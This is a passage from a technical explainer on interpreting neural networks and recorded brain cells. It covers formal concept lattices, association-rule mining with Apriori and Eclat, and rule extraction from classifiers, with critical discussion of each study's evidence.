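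Endres and Földiák used their random tables of ten images and ten cells to study how the lattice changes with the share of active cells. Every image in a table activated the same number of cells, either one, two or five (10, 20 or 50 per cent). No two images in a table activated exactly the same cells.

With one active cell per image, each image must have a cell to itself. The lattice then has twelve concepts, ten of them side by side between the top and the bottom. Each of the ten introduces one image and one cell, meaning that reduced labelling writes both at its circle. With two active cells per image, some images share active cells. With five, the lattice had many more concepts and longer chains from top to bottom, and many of the concepts introduced neither an image nor a cell.

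The extra concepts come from overlaps between images. The set of cells that a group of images has in common forms the intent of a concept, so more overlap usually means more concepts. If each image activates two of the ten cells at random, two images have no cell in common about 62 per cent of the time. If each activates five, this happens only about 0.4 per cent of the time, and the two images share about two and a half cells on average.

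Suppose one image activates cells 1 to 5 and another activates cells 3 to 7. Their overlap, cells 3, 4 and 5, is the intent of a concept, but no image labels that concept because every image activates five cells. One of the three cells would label it only if every image that activates that cell also activated the other two. Reduced labelling writes each of the ten images and ten cells once, so at most twenty concepts have a label and the rest have none.

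Sparse activity isn't always better, though, because it allows fewer combinations. There are 45 ways to activate two of ten cells and 252 ways to activate five. But identifying an image from a dense code requires observing many cells. Endres and colleagues regard sparse codes as a favourable compromise, although they add that the best structure depends on how things in the environment are related.

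### Names, noise and use

The names in the table of six concepts did not come from the mathematics. Ganter and colleagues warn that a formal concept is "much, much narrower" than a human one. They argue that there is no set of all chairs, because whether something is a chair is a matter of interpretation, and that interpretation has already happened by the time a data table exists. The theory also doesn't rank the units in an intent by importance. Kwuida and Ignatov score importance with the Shapley value from game theory, which measures what an attribute contributes across all the combinations it could be part of.

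Noise is a more practical problem, because the definition of a formal concept allows no exceptions. If n1 responds to the human face slightly too weakly to pass the threshold, the table loses one cross, and n1 is active only on the monkey face. The concept "face" then disappears from the lattice, and a new implication appears, {n1} → {n2}, which would mean that every image that activates the face unit shows a monkey. Endres and colleagues acknowledge that turning graded responses into crosses inevitably adds noise.

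Finally, the lattice comes entirely from the table of crosses, so it cannot show whether the network uses any of its concepts either.

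## What have concept lattices shown about brain cells and image classifiers?

After their invented table of four images, Endres and Földiák built tables from recordings of cells in a macaque monkey's STSa, an area of the temporal lobe with cells that respond to faces. The monkey kept its eyes still while pictures appeared for 55 milliseconds each, with no gaps between them. The full set of 1,704 pictures included human and monkey heads and bodies, other animals, fruit, landscapes, abstract drawings and cartoons.

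The recordings covered 26 cells, but the experimenters had tested each cell on only 600 or 1,200 of the pictures, and a formal context needs an entry for every combination of picture and cell. Endres and Földiák dropped the cells with unreliable responses, then used formal concept analysis to find complete tables among the rest. For this step, a cross meant that a cell had been tested on a picture, so each formal concept was a set of cells and a set of pictures in which every cell had been tested on every picture. They chose two large concepts as their tables. Table A has 364 pictures and 13 cells, and table B has 600 pictures and 12 cells. In the tables they analysed, a cross means that the picture probably produced a strong response from the cell, with the threshold for "strong" estimated statistically.

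### More detail for monkey faces

Both lattices were too large to print on a page, so Endres and Földiák published parts of them. One part of lattice A contained only faces. The top concepts had three cells in their intents and introduced human and cartoon faces. Further down, most concepts introduced a single monkey face, and the lowest concepts had seven cells in their intents. Endres and Földiák suggest that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents humans or cartoons. They saw the same pattern in most of the lattices they built.

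In reduced labelling, human faces at the same circle activated exactly the same cells, so they can't be distinguished from these recordings. A monkey face alone at a circle activated a combination of cells that no other picture did. The monkey faces may be easier to distinguish partly because they activated more of the recorded cells. There are 1,716 ways to choose seven cells out of 13, but only 286 ways to choose three.

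In 2010, Endres and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings using a table of 310 pictures and 16 cells. Monkey faces were again near the bottom of the lattice, but so were the faces of the monkey's human caregivers. The brain's extra detail therefore could not be limited to faces of its own species, so they widened their explanation to "important" faces. Familiarity would explain the result equally well, since the monkey presumably saw its caregivers every day.

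The order of the faces depended little on the threshold between weak and strong responses. In the 2008 study, a stricter threshold moved some pictures up the lattice but preserved the structures described above. In 2010, Endres and colleagues gave each of three face-selective cells three columns, one for each level of response. Cartoon faces would have moved down if they had produced stronger responses than monkey faces, but they stayed at the top.

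### Where "face" meets "round"

One part of lattice B had two branches. The concepts on the left contained faces, while those on the right also contained other, mostly roundish things. The branches met at the bottom in a concept whose pictures showed round faces. A tree would have had to put these pictures on only one of the branches.

Endres and Földiák see this as a hint of a "product of experts", Geoffrey Hinton's term for a code in which each part imposes a condition and the thing represented has to satisfy them all. But the extent of a meet is always the overlap of two concepts' extents, so once an observer accepts the labels "face" and "round" for two concepts, the concept below both can contain only round faces, if it contains anything. The findings from the recordings are that the overlap was not empty and that the labels fitted.

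The evidence for the labels is the shuffling test described earlier, but Endres and Földiák do not report how many concepts their naive observer could name before and after the shuffle. The test also cannot show that the lattice's shape is special, because shuffling leaves the shape unchanged. Showing that would require comparing the lattice with lattices built from random tables that have the same number of crosses.

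The 2010 paper offers another argument for a product of experts. Most cells first appeared directly below the top of the lattice, so activity in one cell generally did not imply activity in another. One of the few exceptions was cell 89l4, because every picture that activated it also activated cell 90l1. Endres and colleagues conclude that the cells represent largely independent pieces of information. However, an implication must hold for every picture, so two cells that agreed on 99 of 100 pictures could look as independent in the diagram as two cells with nothing in common.

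They also found that about seven active cells were enough for quite specific concepts. This would suit a real brain cell, which can connect to only about one in ten million of the brain's other cells. They say they can only speculate about whether seven would still be enough with many more pictures and cells.

### Cells recorded at different times

Each row of these tables combines responses from different occasions. The row for a monkey face may have seven crosses, but nobody observed all seven cells active at the same time. Suppose each cell responds on 80 per cent of viewings. If the cells fail independently, all seven respond together on about 21 per cent of viewings. If they always fail together, the figure is 80 per cent. Separate recordings can't distinguish these cases, but as a signal to a cell that receives input from all seven, the concept would be reliable if they fail together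 and nearly useless if they fail independently.

Both papers therefore call for recording many cells at once to learn whether real brains use the concepts. Such recordings would show which combinations occur, but showing that the brain uses the concepts would also require interfering with the cells, much as experiments on artificial networks remove units.

### From single cells to brain scans

Endres, Adam and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the Semantic Structure of Human fMRI Brain Recordings*, applied the method to human brain activity. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. It covers large regions at once, but each voxel averages over a great many cells. Participants viewed 72 grey photographs of mammals, birds, vegetables, flowers, furniture, vehicles, tools and musical instruments.

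The study compared V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes much later. Endres and colleagues selected the 100 voxels in each region that carried the most information about the photographs. They then trained a statistical model to explain the activity of these voxels with a few yes-or-no attributes. They used these inferred attributes as the columns of the table, whereas the columns in the monkey tables were individual cells.

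In the simplest lattice for IT, animals made up 18 of the 20 photographs in one concept and none of the 52 in the other. With five attributes, the IT lattice also had concepts for plants and for a mixture of tools, furniture and vehicles. The V1 lattices had no such categories, even though they separated the photographs more finely. With five attributes, 21 concepts introduced photographs in V1, compared with 12 in IT.

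The 2012 study also replaced the naive observer with a numerical test. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale. The table was used to predict that one pair would be at least as similar as another if it shared at least the same attributes and no additional attribute separated it. With five attributes, the ratings agreed with 75.5 per cent of these predictions. When Endres and colleagues shuffled the photographs, agreement averaged 61.7 per cent. Chance is above 50 per cent because ties count as agreement. The gap was far too large to be luck for every number of attributes they tried, from two to ten. This is better evidence than the 2008 shuffling test that the groupings match the way people see the pictures.

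### Images and classes in the same columns

Every unit in an artificial network responds to the same input in the same run, and the weights are known. Hirth and Hanika use both the activations and the weights in *Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks* (2022, revised 2026). They describe a classifier's last hidden layer with two tables, each with one column per unit. The object view has a row for each image and contains the units' activations. The class view has a row for each class and contains the weights from the units to that class's output.

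The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations a, with weights w and usually a constant b:

score(class) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b

A class's row of weights can therefore be read as a profile of the activations that favour that class. Hirth and Hanika also made a binary version of each table, using a threshold of zero and their second set of columns, which records inactivity. An image and a class can then be compared unit by unit.

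They tested the views on Fruits-360, a set of photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable. They trained five networks, four of which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and gave each a last hidden layer of only 16 units. The units used tanh, a function with outputs between −1 and 1, because the binary tables preserved much less of the networks' behaviour when the units used ReLU.

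Hirth and Hanika then replaced the last step of each network with simpler classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier picks the class whose row is closest to the image's row. A decision tree picks the class by applying a series of tests, such as whether unit 5 is above 0.3. The table gives each network's accuracy and the fidelity of its simpler classifiers, in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Nearest neighbour, real values | Nearest neighbour, binary | Tree, real values | Tree, binary |
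|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 1.7 | 87.9 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 1.8 | 97.7 |
| ResNet50 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 1.8 | 95.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 1.3 | 98.8 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 0.7 | 93.4 |

The nearest-neighbour results on real values are less impressive than they look, because the stand-in does almost the same calculation as the network. The squared distance between an image's row a and a class's row w is |a|² − 2a·w + |w|², where a·w is the sum of products in the network's score. Since |a|² is the same for every class, the nearest class is the one with the largest a·w − |w|²/2. These five networks have no constant b, so they choose the class with the largest a·w. The two methods differ only when some classes have much larger weights than others.

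The binary results are more informative. In this case the stand-in ignores the sizes of all activations and weights and picks the class that matches the image on the most units. Sixteen yes-or-no values per image were enough to reproduce at least 96 per cent of each network's decisions, so binarising lost very little for these networks.

### Why did the tree fail?

On real values, the tree's fidelity was at most 1.8 per cent, and its accuracy was equally low. Random guessing among 131 fruits would be right about 0.8 per cent of the time. On binary values, the same kind of tree was between 86 and 98 per cent accurate. Hirth and Hanika present this as a benefit of the binary view, but they do not explain why the tree did so badly on real values.

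The real values include all the information in the binary table, which records only whether each unit is above zero. A tree that works with real values can split on that same threshold. If trained in the ordinary way on thousands of rows of activations, it should therefore have done about as well as the binary tree, or better.

A possible explanation for both results is that the tree was learned from the class view and then applied to the object view. Suppose the weights from a unit to two fruits are 0.3 and 0.5. The tree might separate the fruits by testing whether the value is above 0.4. But if photographs of both fruits give the unit an activation of about 0.9, the tree sends both down the same branch. After binarisation, weights and activations are on the same scale and the tree can only test whether a value is above zero, so the splits it learned from the weights also work on the activations.

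If this happened, the difference between 2 and 98 per cent comes from a mismatch of scales and is not evidence that concepts are easier to find in binary data. Training a tree on the activations of the training photographs would settle the question.

### Fruits with the same row

Two classes are indistinguishable in the binary class view if their weights have the same sign for all 16 units. This happened once in InceptionV3, for plum and a variety of cherry, and once in EfficientNetB0, for two kinds of apple, Red 1 and Pink Lady. In the lattice, every concept that contains either fruit in a pair also contains the other.

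The fruits that share a row here look alike, which would rarely happen if coin tosses decided the signs. A shared row alone is not remarkable, because coin tosses would give two of the 131 fruits the same row in about one network in eight.

The networks may still be able to tell these fruits apart, because they use the sizes of the weights as well as the signs. Both classify more than 98 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The shared rows suggest which fruits the networks might confuse, and checking their mistakes on those fruits would show whether they do.

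Comparing rows directly is enough to find identical ones, but a lattice also shows how similar different rows are. Hirth and Hanika counted how many concepts each pair among red apple, Pink Lady, plum and cherry shared, and drew the part of the hierarchy that contains these four fruits. Looking at only these four fruits also got around the size of the full lattices, which had thousands of concepts even without the columns for inactivity.

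### Describing units by colour and shape

Hirth and Hanika linked units to words for the fruits' colours, shapes and biological families, taking the families from Wikipedia. They used subgroup discovery, a search for combinations of conditions that pick out a group in which some property is unusually common. The search works from units to descriptions and from descriptions to units.

In one direction they found the loose rule for "orange" mentioned earlier, which requires units 9, 13 and 14 to all be on the negative side and has a confidence of about 0.54. How good that confidence is depends on how common orange fruits are. If one fruit in ten were orange, a fruit that met the rule would be more than five times as likely to be orange as one chosen at random, although the rule would still be wrong nearly half the time.

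In the other direction, unit 13 is negative for fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. This is compatible with the first rule, in which a negative unit 13 is a sign of orange, because unit 13 can also be negative for many fruits of other colours, and units 9 and 14 then narrow the group down. But these four absent traits hardly describe what the unit represents.

Some of these rules may also be due to chance. Each of the 16 units can be on the positive or the negative side, which gives 4,480 possible conditions on three units, and there are only 131 fruits to test them on. For almost any property, some of these conditions will fit fairly well. Shuffling the descriptions among the fruits and repeating the search would show how many rules of this quality turn up by accident.

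### A table with three dimensions

An activation table cannot show what a network does with a pattern, partly because it contains no weights. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, adds the weights to the table, though only for very small networks. In the test case, a network predicts whether someone will donate blood, using four facts expressed as numbers between 0 and 1: how recently they last gave, how often, how much in total, and how long ago they started.

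The network's 16 inputs are calculated from these four numbers. Each input stands for one way of combining the facts or their opposites, such as "recent, often, much and not long ago". Its value is the product of the facts' values, using 1 minus the value for an opposite. With only two facts, valued 0.8 and 0.1, the input for "the first but not the second" would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

The network has a single layer of five ReLU units. Each unit is either active or inactive for a given person, so the people fall into at most 2⁵ = 32 groups. Everyone in a group has the same row in the activation table. Within a group, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the 16 inputs. Schmitt rounds these weights and writes them as seven-digit binary numbers. This gives a three-dimensional table of groups, inputs and digit positions, with a cross wherever the digit is 1. Triadic concept analysis finds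 the largest boxes full of crosses, as ordinary formal concept analysis finds the largest rectangles in a two-dimensional table.

Each box becomes a logical statement about the inputs, with its weight in the score and the groups it applies to. The network classified 74 per cent of the people correctly, and the logical statements were just as accurate. Four concepts covered the five most important groups, which included 305 of the 356 people, and each concept was at least 70 per cent accurate on the people it covered. The simplest describes people who gave recently, often and in large amounts, and who started giving not long ago. Everyone it picked out was a donor, but it picked out only 9 per cent of the donors it could have. The figures for the concepts come from the training data.

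The statements describe what the network computes, since they come from the weights that produce the output. But Schmitt calls two of the resulting logic trees hard to interpret and examines their branches one at a time. The number of inputs also doubles with each additional fact, so a network with 20 facts would need more than a million inputs.

### Starting from the lattice

Other researchers have reversed the procedure and used a lattice to design or train a network. In 2017 Kuznetsov, Makhazhanov and Ushakov proposed networks whose structure comes from a concept lattice, and in 2024 Kuznetsov and Zueva, in *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts*, added a step that first clusters related columns of the data. Their networks, with hidden units for ten selected concepts, beat standard methods at predicting loan approvals but were behind the best of them on wine quality and mammograms.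 Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, work with larger image classifiers. They build a lattice from classes and their known attributes, so that "animal" comes above "feline", and train earlier parts of the network to recognise the general attributes and later parts the specific ones. Because people supplied the concepts, the results do not show that ordinary training would produce them. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 91.9 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for a network that learned all the attributes in one layer. A hierarchy written by GPT-4 did almost as well, at 91.5 per cent, so the gain does not depend on having a formal concept lattice. When Vemuri and colleagues switched off 1 per cent of the attributes at random, accuracy fell to 60.6 per cent with the lattice but only to 89.2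 per cent with GPT-4's hierarchy. They take this as a sign that the network trained with the lattice relies on its attributes while the other passes information around them, but it could also mean that the lattice-trained network is fragile.

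## How does association-rule mining find units that fire together?

Association-rule mining allows exceptions and counts them, whereas a single exception breaks an implication in a concept lattice. A rule X → Y means that inputs activating all the units in X usually activate those in Y too, and the analyst decides how often this must happen for the rule to be accepted.

### Support, confidence and lift

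Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, judge a rule by two numbers. Its support is the share of all inputs that activate every unit in X and Y. Its confidence is the share of the inputs activating X that also activate Y:

support(X → Y) = support(X ∪ Y)

confidence(X → Y) = support(X ∪ Y) / support(X)

An implication between units that are active together in at least one image is a rule with confidence 1. The odd implications from the table of four images, such as {n1, n3} → {n2}, are excluded. No image activates both n1 and n3, so calculating that rule's confidence would mean dividing by zero.

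Take the rule n2 → n1 in the same table. Only the monkey face activates both units, so the support is 1/4. Unit n2 is active on two images and n1 on one of those two, so the confidence is 1/2. That might pass for a moderate tendency, but n1 is active on half of all the images anyway. Learning that n2 is active tells us nothing about n1. A third number, lift, makes this visible by dividing the confidence by how common the right side is:

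lift(X → Y) = confidence(X → Y) / support(Y)

For n2 → n1, the lift is (1/2) / (1/2) = 1, the value for statistically independent units. A lift above 1 means the two sides of a rule occur together more often than independent units would, and a lift below 1 means they do so less often.

The problem is worse when the right side of the rule is a common class. If 90 per cent of the photographs show dogs, a unit that fires at random still gives the rule "unit → dog" a confidence of about 90 per cent. For this reason, *BIRDNet* (2026), which describes a way to build neural networks from mined rules, reports lift as well as confidence.

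Lift can mislead too. Suppose the table had an extra column for the label "spider". The rule n3 → spider would have a lift of 4, the highest possible with four images, even though only one image supports it. Lift is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "most inputs that activate this unit are spiders" from "most spiders activate this unit". Confidence can distinguish them, and support shows how many inputs the rule is based on.

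### How Apriori avoids most of the counting

Twenty units have more than a million combinations, but Agrawal and Srikant's Apriori algorithm skips most of them. An input that activates three units also activates any two of them, so a set of units can never be more common than a smaller set inside it. If a set falls below the minimum support, the algorithm can therefore ignore every larger set that contains it.

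Agrawal and Srikant demonstrate this on a tiny shop database, which works just as well as an activation table with four inputs and five units:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input A | × | | × | × | |
| input B | | × | × | | × |
| input C | × | × | × | | × |
| input D | | × | | | × |

The minimum support is two inputs. Apriori goes through the table once for each size of set:

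| Pass | Sets counted, with the number of inputs | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 (2), u2 (3), u3 (3), u4 (1), u5 (3) | u1, u2, u3, u5 |
| 2 | u1 u2 (1), u1 u3 (2), u1 u5 (1), u2 u3 (2), u2 u5 (3), u3 u5 (2) | u1 u3, u2 u3, u2 u5, u3 u5 |
| 3 | u2 u3 u5 (2) | u2 u3 u5 |

Between passes, the algorithm builds the next candidates in two steps. It first joins pairs of kept sets that differ only in their last unit, so u2 u3 and u2 u5 give u2 u3 u5. Then it prunes any candidate that contains a set one unit smaller that is not on the kept list. u2 u3 u5 remains a candidate because u3 u5 is also on the list. In another of Agrawal and Srikant's examples, the kept sets of three are 123, 124, 134, 135 and 234. Joining them gives 1234 and 1345, and pruning removes 1345 because 145 is not on the list.

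Apriori counted 12 of the 31 possible sets in the small table and found nine frequent ones. This reduction in counting depends on sparse activity, because if most units are active on most inputs, few sets fall below the minimum support and Apriori can prune little.

The algorithm generates the rules last, without rereading the table, because it has already computed the supports. It tries every split of each frequent set into a left and a right side and keeps the rules with enough confidence. The set {u2, u3, u5} gives {u2, u3} → u5 with confidence 1 and a lift of 4/3. It also gives {u2, u5} → u3 with confidence 2/3, which would pass a minimum of 60 per cent. But u3 is active on three quarters of all inputs, so the lift is only 8/9, which means u3 is slightly less likely than usual to be active when u2 and u5 are.

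Rules with exceptions can't be combined the way implications can. In the table, u1 → u3 has confidence 1 and u3 → u2 has confidence 2/3, yet u1 → u2 has only 1/2. Adding a condition can also lower a rule's confidence. The rule u3 → u2 holds on two of the three inputs where u3 fires, but {u3, u4} → u2 holds on none. So the other rules can't all be derived from a short list, as implications can from the canonical basis, which is one reason mining tends to produce a very large number of rules.

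### Eclat's lists

Apriori reads the whole table again for every size of set. Eclat, one of several algorithms in Zaki (2000), *Scalable Algorithms for Association Mining*, stores the table by column instead, as a list of inputs for each unit. The list for u2 is B, C, D and the list for u3 is A, B, C. Their intersection, B and C, gives the support of the pair without another pass through the table. For u2 u3 u5, Eclat intersects the list it made for u2 u3 with the one for u2 u5. The lists can only get shorter as the sets grow, so the later steps are quick.

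Eclat also searches the sets that begin with u1 separately from those that begin with u2, and so on, so that each part of the search fits in memory. With the same minimum support, the two algorithms find the same sets and differ only in time and memory use. *Frequent item set mining* (Borgelt, 2012) lists both among the best-known methods, alongside FP-Growth and LCM, which is similar to Close-by-One.

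### Closed itemsets are intents

Eclat's list for a set of units B is what formal concept analysis writes as B′, the inputs that activate every unit in B. The resemblance goes further. Data miners call an itemset closed if adding any other unit would lower its support. For itemsets that occur on at least one input, the closed itemsets are exactly the intents of formal concepts. The proof takes two sentences:

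A set of units B is an intent exactly when B = B″, meaning that no unit outside B is active on every input in B′. Adding a unit from outside B lowers the support unless that unit is active on every input in B′, so B is an intent exactly when adding each unit outside B would lower the support.

In the table of five units, the pair u2 u3 is frequent but not closed, since the two inputs that activate both units also activate u5. Only four of the nine frequent sets are closed: u3, u1 u3, u2 u5 and u2 u3 u5. These four contain all the information in the nine, because any set has the same support as its closure. Mining closed itemsets above a minimum support therefore means computing the upper part of the concept lattice, where the extents are large. Kwuida and Ignatov write that rules with exceptions appeared first in formal concept analysis, under the name "partial implications".

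The lattice also shows a rule's confidence. Moving down from "monkey" to "monkey face" keeps one of two images, so the confidence of n2 → n1 is 1/2. Formal concept analysis describes the table as a hierarchy, while association-rule mining describes the same table as rules with exceptions.

A rule can hold even if some inputs activate the units on its left side but not those on its right. However, an input counts towards an itemset only if it activates every unit in the set. Noise therefore lowers the counts for large sets of units, as it would for the seven monkey cells if they failed independently, though mining still copes better with noise than a lattice does.

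### Rules that stand in for the network

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before anyone mined activation tables for concepts. They wanted rules leading from the input to the output that could replace the network, or at least explain its answers. Such rules succeed if they give the same answers as the network. Mining for rules among units doesn't require the network's output, and a rule between two units can be true without affecting any answer.

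An early example is *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995). In its main test, a network had to sort invented people into two groups by nine facts such as salary, age and education. The experimenters had assigned the groups using a known formula. The method removed connections from the trained network for as long as accuracy stayed above 90 per cent, retraining it along the way. This cut the network from more than 350 connections to 17 and from four hidden units to three. The method then rounded each hidden unit's activation to one of two or three typical values, which left 18 possible combinations. Lu and colleagues worked out the network's answer for each combination and traced the hidden units' values back to the inputs.

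The four extracted rules were equivalent to the original formula. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, produced 18 rules for the same task. Across eight such tasks, Lu and colleagues found that the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. The method uses the hidden units only as an intermediate step, and they don't appear in the final rules. Those rules also describe the pruned network, which is much smaller than the one that training first produced.

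Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried the same idea on deep networks, one layer at a time, predicting whether a unit is active from the units in the layer before it. Their rules have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", which suits a unit that adds up its inputs. For example, "at least two of u1 active, u2 active and u3 inactive" can be met by any of three pairs of conditions. To limit the search, they ranked the earlier units by the size of their weights and, for each N, considered only the top N. They scored each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity.

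Short rules worked well for the output layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they were 98.7 per cent accurate, compared with 99.6 per cent for rules of any length. These figures make the rules look slightly better than they are, because each rule predicts one output unit, and with ten digits, always predicting "inactive" would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In the hidden layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate. They suggest that many inputs to a hidden unit each matter too little to be included in the rule but together have a large effect. They acknowledge that their search could have missed better rules. Short, accurate rules were also hard to find for the output layer of one network, whose earlier layers had learned to reproduce images before the output layer learned to classify them.

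In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) extracted logic rules from ResNet50, a large classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, they chose the 15 units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class's score, and gave each unit the threshold that best separated the class from the others. They then recorded every combination of active and inactive units that images of the class produced. An image satisfies the class's rule if it matches any of these combinations. The rules classified 71.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the network.

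Losing only five points is impressive for so few units per class. But each rule has 236 alternatives on average, each with 15 conditions, so nobody could understand a rule at a glance. Geng and colleagues also give a short version with named units, in which an image with a "nose", "ears" and "legs" is an English springer, a breed of dog. They report that this fits all 892 springers. That figure is the confidence of the reversed rule, from the breed to the body parts. It doesn't measure how many other dogs have a nose, ears and legs, and judging by the names alone, nearly all of them would.

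Association-rule mining overlaps with rule extraction when a class label is added to each row. The mining then produces a list of sets of units associated with a class, but does not try to reproduce the whole network. The rule-extraction tool Prophecy infers rules from activations, which it can treat as on or off (*Prophecy*, 2025).

### Photographs as shopping baskets

*Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to find details that reveal what a photograph shows, such as the wheels of a motorbike, using only labels for whole photographs. The method cuts each photograph into overlapping patches of 128 by 128 pixels and runs every patch through an image classifier. Each patch becomes one row of a table, with crosses for the 20 most active of the 4,096 units in one layer and a label for whether the photograph belongs to the class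 of interest. Whether a unit gets a cross therefore depends on its rank within the patch, not on a fixed activation threshold.

They first checked how much information this discards by training a simple classifier to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. The classifier was 65.2 per cent accurate with all the activations and 56.3 per cent accurate with only the 20 strongest per patch. Replacing those 20 activations with plain crosses raised accuracy to 59.2 per cent, so the loss came from dropping the weaker units, and keeping the exact sizes of the strong activations did not help.

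Apriori then searched for sets of units that occurred in more than 0.01 per cent of patches and implied the class with a minimum confidence of between 30 and 80 per cent, depending on the photographs and the network. The search took 23 seconds for about 200,000 patches, much less than computing the activations. With that many patches, a pattern could rest on just over 20 of them. If one patch in twenty came from the class, a rule with 60 per cent confidence would have a lift of 12, meaning that patches with those units would be 12 times as likely as the average patch to come from that class.

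Patches that shared a pattern usually looked alike, showing for example horses' faces, the fronts of locomotives or washing machines in launderettes. To test whether the patterns were useful, Li and colleagues merged similar ones, trained a detector for each merged group and classified the indoor scenes by the detectors' responses. With 50 detectors per class, accuracy was 69.7 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the same network's activations on whole photographs. Part of that gain could come from looking at patches at several scales. Two other methods also used patches and the same network but grouped the patches without mining. The better of them reached 63.9 per cent, so the mined patterns themselves seem to add about six percentage points.

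A pattern can predict a class without depicting it. Li and colleagues checked where the detectors responded in photographs with labelled outlines. For ten of twenty classes, including cats, cars and trains, the leading detectors all responded to the object itself. For "person", 60 per cent of them responded mainly to other objects, and for "boat", 35 per cent responded mainly to the background, such as a coastline. These are still valid association rules, since boats do tend to be near coasts, but someone who named the units after the class on the right side of the rule would get the concept wrong.

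### The filters behind a prediction

Li and colleagues' patterns describe what tends to appear in photographs of a class, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, restricted the table to the parts of an image that had influenced the network's answer. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of how much each region contributed to the predicted class. They selected patches from the hottest regions and checked that blanking them out changed the score for the class. For each patch, they listed the predicted class and the filters of the last convolutional layer that were most active there.

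This design differs from the 2015 one in two ways. The network always received the whole image, whereas Li and colleagues gave it isolated patches, which look different from its training images. The label is also the network's own prediction, right or wrong, so the rules describe the network's behaviour and only indirectly describe huskies or swimming pools.

Meynen and colleagues used the Eclat algorithm to find, separately for each class, sets of filters that occurred in at least half of the class's patches. They then turned these sets into rules from filters to classes and, for each class, kept the ten rules with the highest product of support and confidence. Some filters appeared in the rules for several classes. In ResNet50, filters 1583 and 1634 appeared in the rules for Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, which look similar. In VGG16, an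 older classifier, one group of filters appeared in the rules for artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees. Meynen and colleagues see similar visual patterns in these very different things, so the group may respond to a texture that is not itself one of the classes.

To test whether the networks used the mined filters, they set the filters' activations to zero for one class at a time, measured accuracy on that class and averaged over all 1,000 classes. They tried listing 5, 10 or 25 filters per patch. For comparison, they also zeroed random filters and the filters chosen by an earlier method that Oramas published with two other colleagues in 2019.

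| Filters silenced | Average number per class | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| random | 10 | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| mined, 5 per patch | 6.8 | 55.2% | 71.1% |
| mined, 10 per patch | 10.2 | 45.7% | 68.6% |
| mined, 25 per patch | 8.8 | 53.9% | 71.3% |
| earlier method | 5.4 | 50.5% | 69.7% |

Silencing about ten mined filters lowered VGG16's performance by 26 percentage points, while silencing ten random ones made almost no difference. VGG16 clearly uses the mined filters. ResNet50's performance fell by only 7.5 points. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, compared with 512 in VGG16's, so ten filters are a much smaller share, and the others may make up for the loss.

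The earlier method did nearly as much damage as mining did, with about half as many filters. The mined set closest to it in size was larger, at 6.8 filters, but did less damage in both networks. The earlier method therefore seems to have chosen its filters better, and the largest drop in the table is probably due in large part to the number of filters silenced.

Random filters are also a weak baseline, because many of them are probably almost inactive on any given image, and silencing an inactive filter changes nothing. A stronger baseline would be to silence the ten filters with the highest average activation in the same patches, without any mining. If that reduced accuracy as much, the effect would be due to the heat maps and the ranking by activation, and searching for combinations would have added little. Meynen and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also measured accuracy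 only on the class whose filters they had silenced, so their test couldn't distinguish a filter that matters for every class from one that matters only for huskies.

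## How can a few useful rules be chosen from millions?

If ten units are always active together, and often enough to pass the minimum support, Apriori leads to 57,002 rules with a confidence of 1 that all describe this same fact. There are so many because each unit can go on the left side of a rule, on the right side or on neither.

Ten units that are active together form 1,023 combinations. In a table without noise, closed itemsets would reduce these to one set of all ten units. But if each unit sometimes misses its threshold while the other nine are active, every combination becomes a closed itemset. Raising the minimum support doesn't help much either. The redundant combinations have similar support, so a higher minimum tends to keep or remove them together, and it removes rules about rarer things first.

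Fischer and colleagues point out that methods based on frequency or significance tests typically return millions of rules even for small tables. These methods judge each rule by itself. The alternative is to judge a rule by what it adds to the others.

### Rules that shorten a message

Fischer and colleagues' method, ExplaiNN, relies on the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending an activation table to someone who must be able to restore every cross. A rule can make the message shorter, but the message then has to include the rule. The best set of rules M for a table D is the one with the lowest total

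L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the rules and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the table with their help.

Without rules, the message lists the inputs that activate each unit. If a unit is active on k of n inputs, there are C(n, k) possible lists, the number of ways to choose k things from n, so identifying the right one takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. With a rule X → Y, the message only has to identify which of the inputs that activate X also activate Y, and then list any other inputs that activate Y. The rules can't form a cycle, because the receiver has to know which inputs activate X before using the rule to reconstruct Y.

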